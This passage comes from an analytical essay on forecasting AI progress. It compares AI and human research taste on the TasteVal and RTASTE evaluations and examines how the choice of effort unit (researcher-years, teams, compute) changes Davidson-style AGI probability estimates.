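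The difference in final results was smaller than a multiplier of 2.3 suggests. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 14% larger than the best expert's. It reached the expert's level quickly but improved little in the remaining hours. The multiplier's 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

The test doesn't show how much research taste varies between people. Jaffe and Sherburn mention a large variance in the experts' performance but give no figure for it, and taking the best attempt on each problem hides the differences. If experts vary as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three would typically have about 1.5 times the median taste. Opus 5.5 would then be about 3.4 times as good as a typical expert, not far below the ratio of 4 that two of the forecasters assume for top researchers.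 The comparison is rough because the experts may not be typical of a frontier laboratory's staff.

Each problem also gave quick and accurate feedback, whereas laboratories often first have to work out how to measure progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall wasn't statistically significant. The human experts had worked on the easier version, with the scoring method visible, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

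The strongest experts began by checking how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. The models often lacked this judgement, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. People had little advantage in originality. An AI reviewer found no newly invented component in the experts' solutions or in the 540 model solutions it classified. Most of the experts had combined known techniques.

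Models are catching up quickly on this kind of task. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of this trend into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's values for the other parameters, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The calculation assumes that models improve just as quickly at deciding which problems are worth solving, a skill TasteVal doesn't test.

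### Choosing what to test

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing that ability. Six AI models each received seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. They predicted the results and ranked the experiments before a separate agent tried to run all of them. Three models, two of them among the six tested, judged which experiments were sound, valuable and new.

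Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team. In a team, two copies of the model drafted experiments separately, a third criticised them, and a fourth chose the final five. Teams produced an average of 0.71 more good experiments out of five, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52, so the true difference could be zero. Each set of five cost about $24 from a team, compared with $15 from a single researcher. Single researchers produced 13 good experiments per $100 and teams produced 11.

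The models were better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. Their top choice was the one the judges valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But taking whichever experiment the model had written first worked about as well. Kanke also mentions an earlier study in which AI judges matched experts' preferences between research proposals little better than chance.

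Agents that seemed independent often had the same idea. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both when working alone and when working in teams. A forecaster who counted these as eight separate efforts would overstate how much of the possible research they had covered. Only 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction.

These results are weak evidence of how models compare with people, because no human researchers took part and models did all the judging. Every experiment also went ahead regardless of its rank. An agent with a limited budget might choose more carefully.

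### Whether judgement becomes scarcer

If AI makes engineering faster, the remaining work will matter more. Suppose a project needs eight weeks of engineering and two weeks of judgement, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting results. Agents that work eight times as fast reduce the engineering to one week, so judgement takes two-thirds of the project's time instead of a fifth. A researcher who could make the same decisions in half the time would then shorten the project by 33%, compared with 10% without the agents.

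That doesn't necessarily mean the quality weight should be larger. In the AI Futures Model's formula, a researcher with four times the median taste gets four times as much as the median researcher from the same experiments, whether the laboratory runs ten or a thousand. The gap between their results grows with the number of experiments, which could justify higher pay, but the ratio stays at 4.

Agents could make researchers more equally productive. In Shockley's explanation of productivity, someone 50% better than average at eight skills produces 25.6 times the average. If agents did the work behind four of those skills equally well for everybody, the same person would produce only about five times the average. A brilliant programmer would lose much of their advantage, while a researcher with good ideas and poor programming skills would gain.

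People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and planning makes up a very small share of what its agents write. Kanke cites a risk assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or making budget decisions at four frontier laboratories.

This may soon change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Their forecast changed after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

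If AI matches the best researchers' judgement, a laboratory could apply it to every experiment at once, and differences between its human staff would matter far less. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, as Kanke's repeated experiments suggest. A fixed quality weight also wouldn't suit an AI researcher, because its judgement depends on how much compute it uses to think. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Since a laboratory can improve its AI's judgement by using more compute, a forecaster who counts compute and research taste separately could easily count that improvement twice.

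## When changing the unit changes the forecast

Whatever a forecaster counts, the number of trials depends only on how many times larger the total becomes. If total effort grows from *E*₁ to *E*₂, the number of 1% increases is

ln(*E*₂/*E*₁) / ln(1.01)

A field that goes from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 gets about 70 trials, and so does a field that goes from one million to two million.

Since Davidson matches a typical field's forecast to the one from calendar years, it is simplest to resize the trial so that a typical field gets one a year and AI gets *k*. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then about

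16*k* / (299 + 80*k*)

Here 16*k* is the number of trials in those 16 years, and 80*k* is the number in the whole period since 1956. If *k* is 1, the forecast is 16/379, or 4.2%, the same as with calendar years. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year and the number in a typical field by 4.3%, *k* is ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5, and the forecast is 8%. The formula assumes that both growth rates have been constant since 1956.

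### How much growth matters

Davidson calculated the forecast for several growth rates, and the formula reproduces his results to within a tenth of a percentage point. He also tried a typical growth rate of 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields in Bloom and colleagues' data.

| Yearly growth in AI researchers | AGI by 2036, if typical growth is 4.3% | AGI by 2036, if typical growth is 8.6% |
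|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

These figures date from 2021 and show how large the effect of growth is, not the current odds of AGI.

Growth of 21% is seven times as fast as growth of 3%, but the forecast is only about three and a half times as high. Faster growth adds future trials but also means more trials have already failed. The formula can't give more than 16/80, or 20%, however large *k* becomes.

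A recent acceleration could break through that ceiling, because it adds future trials without adding past failures. But total researcher-years respond slowly. If the number of researchers has been growing by 11% a year and growth jumps to 30%, total researcher-years grow by only 13% in the first year and about 20% in the fifth. This is partly why Davidson found that it made little difference whether a field had always grown by 16% a year or had grown by 11% until 2020 and by 16% afterwards.

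### Weights that cancel

Suppose a forecaster counts every AI researcher as three. *E*₁ and *E*₂ both triple, so their ratio and the forecast stay the same.

The same is true when researchers are very unequal. A weighted sum of individuals is the head-count multiplied by the average weight, so a constant average weight cancels. It doesn't matter whether the top 1% of researchers do 2% of the work or 40%, as long as newcomers are as varied as the people already there.

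The rule for combining team members' abilities can cancel out of a forecast even when it isn't a sum. Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimates of the team exponent, *ρ*, imply that a team's weaker members matter most. But if teams keep the same size and mix of abilities, their total output is still a fixed multiple of the head-count.

Suppose crowding leads researchers to duplicate one another's work, so that *N* of them working at the same time provide only *N*^*ν* units of effort, where *ν* is below 1. If *ν* is ½, AI, whose head-count grows by 11% a year, gets about 5.2 trials a year instead of 10.5, and a typical field, whose head-count grows by 4.3% a year, gets 2.1 instead of 4.2. To keep the typical field's forecast the same, each trial must have about twice the chance of success. AI still gets about 2.5 times as many trials as the typical field, so its forecast is still 8%.

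This is the reason Davidson gives for leaving *ν* out, in his notes on Open Philanthropy's website.

The penalty no longer cancels if AI is more crowded than other fields. If *ν* is ½ for AI and ¾ for a typical field, *k* falls to about 1.7 and the forecast to 6.1%. Recent models of AI research include a crowding penalty, such as the "stepping-on-toes" parameter in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of AI capability. But a forecaster would need the same parameter for the comparison fields to know whether the penalty changes the forecast.

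### Changes that don't cancel

Unequal ability matters to the forecast if the average ability of researchers changes over time, and there is evidence that it has. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the workforce tripled. They infer this from earnings, using a model of how people choose careers. Part of their evidence is that people who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. They attribute the decline mainly to the expansion of college education.

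The fall works out at about 1.2% a year. The wage-based series behind the 4.3% benchmark probably misses much of it, because Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the pay of male graduates, whose average ability would have fallen as well. If one subtracts the whole decline, effective effort in a typical field grows by about 3.1% a year. The effect on the forecast then depends on what happened to the quality of AI researchers:

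| Average quality of AI researchers | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 9.6% |
| Falls by 1.2% a year, as in research generally | 9.0% |
| Falls by 2.9% a year, in proportion to AI's faster growth | 8.0% |

An equal yearly decline takes away a larger share of the slower field's growth, so it doesn't cancel. The decline cancels only if it is proportional to growth, as it might be if every field recruited less able people as it expanded. AI could be an exception, since high pay lets it attract able people from other fields, but nobody has measured this. Even so, the largest possible change in the table is less than two percentage points.

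By contrast, a change in how people work together has a limited effect. In the earlier example of four researchers working in pairs, moving from mixed pairs to pairs of equals tripled the expected citations. If AI researchers had gone through such a change while other fields had not, it would eventually add about 110 trials, roughly as many as ten years of 11% growth. It would add no more after that, because once all researchers work with their equals, no further sorting is possible.

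AI systems could change the weights much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of an 18-month takeoff as at the beginning. A tenfold rise in the weight of each unit would eventually add about 230 trials. Misjudging how fast AI improves research could therefore affect the forecast far more than misjudging how unequal human researchers are.

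### An invented example with three units

Suppose that each year the number of AI laboratories grows by 7%, their staff grows by 30% and their research compute quadruples. These figures are invented. The forecasts in the table come from the formula above, assuming each unit has always grown at its current rate.

| Unit | Yearly growth | Trials a year in the long run | AGI by 2036, if typical growth is 4.3% | Typical growth that would make the forecast 8% |
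|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7% | 7 | 6% | 2.8% |
| Staff member | 30% | 26 | 12.5% | 11% |
| Compute | Fourfold | 139 | 18% | 74% |

The three counts can't be compared until each has its own typical growth rate, so we can't yet conclude that counting compute makes AGI three times as likely as counting laboratories does. The 4.3% rate is for researchers, and there is no reason to expect laboratories or compute to grow at that rate in a typical field. If compute typically grew by 74% a year and laboratories by 2.8%, fourfold growth in compute would be no more unusual than 7% growth in laboratories.

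The forecast also depends on each unit's history. If compute had grown by 4.3% a year until 2020 and then quadrupled every year, and 4.3% was also the typical rate, the forecast would be about 56% instead of 18%. But quadrupling for 16 years is a four-billion-fold increase, so a forecaster would have to decide when the growth will slow.

### Finding a typical growth rate

There is a rough typical growth rate for researchers. The growth in researchers and in authors per paper implies a rate of about 2.9% for teams. Choosing between the two rates is awkward because Davidson's 11% for AI is really the growth in papers, which are usually the work of teams. If each team publishes a constant number of papers, 2.9% is the right comparison, and the same AI data give a forecast of about 10% instead of 8%.

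To use laboratories as the unit, a forecaster would need to count them consistently across many fields and several decades, with one definition that covers university departments, companies and temporary collaborations.

The problem is worse for compute because Davidson's comparison cases include inventions and mathematical conjectures from before computers existed, so they have no typical growth in compute. He instead estimates an exchange rate, *X*, such that one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as *X* doublings of the largest amount of compute used for a single system.

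His evidence for *X* comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, which is about five and a half doublings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they doubled roughly once in that time, so *X* is about 5.5. Davidson warns that this may be too low, because researchers also contribute in other ways, such as by inventing new designs. He tried three values:

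| *X* | AGI by 2036, if the largest training run costs $100 million by then | AGI by 2036, if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of five, although they all start from the same probability of 1/300 per calendar year. Some of that uncertainty has since been resolved. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so spending probably passed the assumed $100 million twelve years early. The exchange rate is as uncertain as before, and a single test of image recognition is weak evidence for it.

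A forecaster who can't choose between units can average the forecasts based on each, but should then adjust the weights for the absence of AGI so far. In one of Davidson's tests, calendar years and compute each start with half the weight, with *X* equal to 1 and the higher spending assumption. The compute-based forecast gave early success a higher probability, so the absence of AGI by 2020 reduces its weight to 23%, and the combined forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. The same adjustment hardly affects researcher-years with 11% growth. Their weight falls from 50% to 44%, and the combined forecast from 6.1% to 5.9%.

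### Combining staff and compute

Counting staff and compute together avoids choosing between them, but the growth rate of the total depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose the invented laboratories start with equal weights on the two inputs. If *σ* is 1, total input is the square root of staff multiplied by compute, and it grows by a factor of √(1.3 × 4), or about 2.3, each year.

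| *σ* | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Growth in year 10 | Trials a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 times | 1.31 times | 1.30 times | 26 |
| 0.83 | 2.21 times | 1.75 times | 1.46 times | 26 |
| 1 | 2.28 times | 2.28 times | 2.28 times | 83 |
| 2 | 2.47 times | 3.68 times | 3.98 times | 139 |

Growth in the total eventually follows staff, the slower-growing input, if staff and compute are complements, and compute, the faster-growing one, if they are substitutes. This can take a long time. With a *σ* of 0.83, the total still grows by 46% in the tenth year, so a forecast for the next decade shouldn't just use the long-run rate. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of *σ* fall above or below 1 depending on how they measure compute, so the estimates don't settle which input to follow.

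The value of *σ* also determines how much a slowdown in compute growth would matter. If compute only doubled each year, the invented laboratories would get 48 trials a year instead of 83 with a *σ* of 1, a fall of 42%. With a *σ* of 0.5, the slowdown would make no difference in the long run, because staff would still be the slower-growing input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a figure similar to the 42% for a related quantity, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Halving the growth of compute would slow growth in task length by about 45% if labour also contributes to research, and by 50% if only compute does.

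Davidson's exchange rate has the same weakness. He acknowledges in his notes that it assumes a *σ* of 1. With any other value, *X* depends on how much compute and research there already is, so no single number is right for the whole period.

Two inputs may not be enough either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers data, training compute and the compute that AI agents use while doing research as possible bottlenecks. If these are complements, the slowest-growing one eventually limits progress, even if the forecaster hasn't counted it. The weight each input deserves can also change as AI improves. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, only people can do some research tasks, but the share of those tasks shrinks over time. A formula fitted to today's laboratories would therefore give human staff too much weight in the future.

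### Whether research is a series of trials

All these calculations give every trial the same unknown chance of success, but critics object that the earliest attempts had no chance. Davidson suggests that a forecaster who thinks success was impossible in the first ten years could start counting in 1966. This is only a partial solution, because the chance wouldn't jump from zero to its full value in one year.

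Davidson's more important reply is that a forecaster can do without trials and start with a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require. The distribution behind his figures has a long tail, because AGI might take far more effort than anyone expects. He argues that other reasonable distributions, combined with the same assumptions about difficulty and growth, would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, but he admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

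It works only for someone who doesn't know how much remains to be done. In one of his examples, AGI still requires three independent achievements in 2020, each with a first-trial probability of one half. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one remains. Independence is a harsh assumption, because it means that solving many earlier problems gives no reason to expect the last three to be easy. But the example shows that information about the remaining steps can matter far more than the choice of unit.

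The objection also affects some units more than others. If ten experiments must be done in sequence, a hundred times as many researchers or chips may not finish them much sooner. Davidson notes that his researcher-year trial leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time. It counts a thousand people working for one year the same as a hundred people working for ten, although the smaller group has more chances to learn from its results. If AGI requires many sequential steps, rapid growth in staff or compute should raise the forecast by less than the formula implies, and calendar years should get more weight.

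### Comparing the units

Apart from calendar years, every unit in the table also needs a typical growth rate.

| Unit | What it assumes | What data it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | Each year of research is one trial, whatever its scale | A starting date | Effort grows unusually fast or slowly |
| Researcher-year | Average quality and crowding cancel | Numbers of researchers in AI and in typical fields | Compute or AI agents do much more of the work |
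| Weighted researcher-year | People contribute the same amount wherever they work | Changes in average quality in AI and elsewhere | Results depend on colleagues and equipment |
| Team | The average team's effectiveness changes as it does elsewhere | Numbers of teams, counted the same way across fields | Thousands of people work on one model |
| Laboratory | The average laboratory's effectiveness changes as it does elsewhere | A consistent count across fields and decades | Laboratories merge, split or grow |
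| Research compute | People and other inputs don't hold back research | Compute for research alone, and an exchange rate with researcher-years | Comparison fields used little or no compute |
| Research spending | Laboratories choose an efficient mix of inputs | Research budgets and prices over time | Pay rises without more research, or chips become cheaper |
| Staff and compute combined | *σ* and the weights are known and stable | Both inputs, their weights and *σ* | *σ* could be above or below 1 |
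| Engineering capacity, including AI agents | An experiment or agent-workday has a known value | Completed experiments, delays and the value of agents' work | Agents improve quickly, and earlier fields had none |
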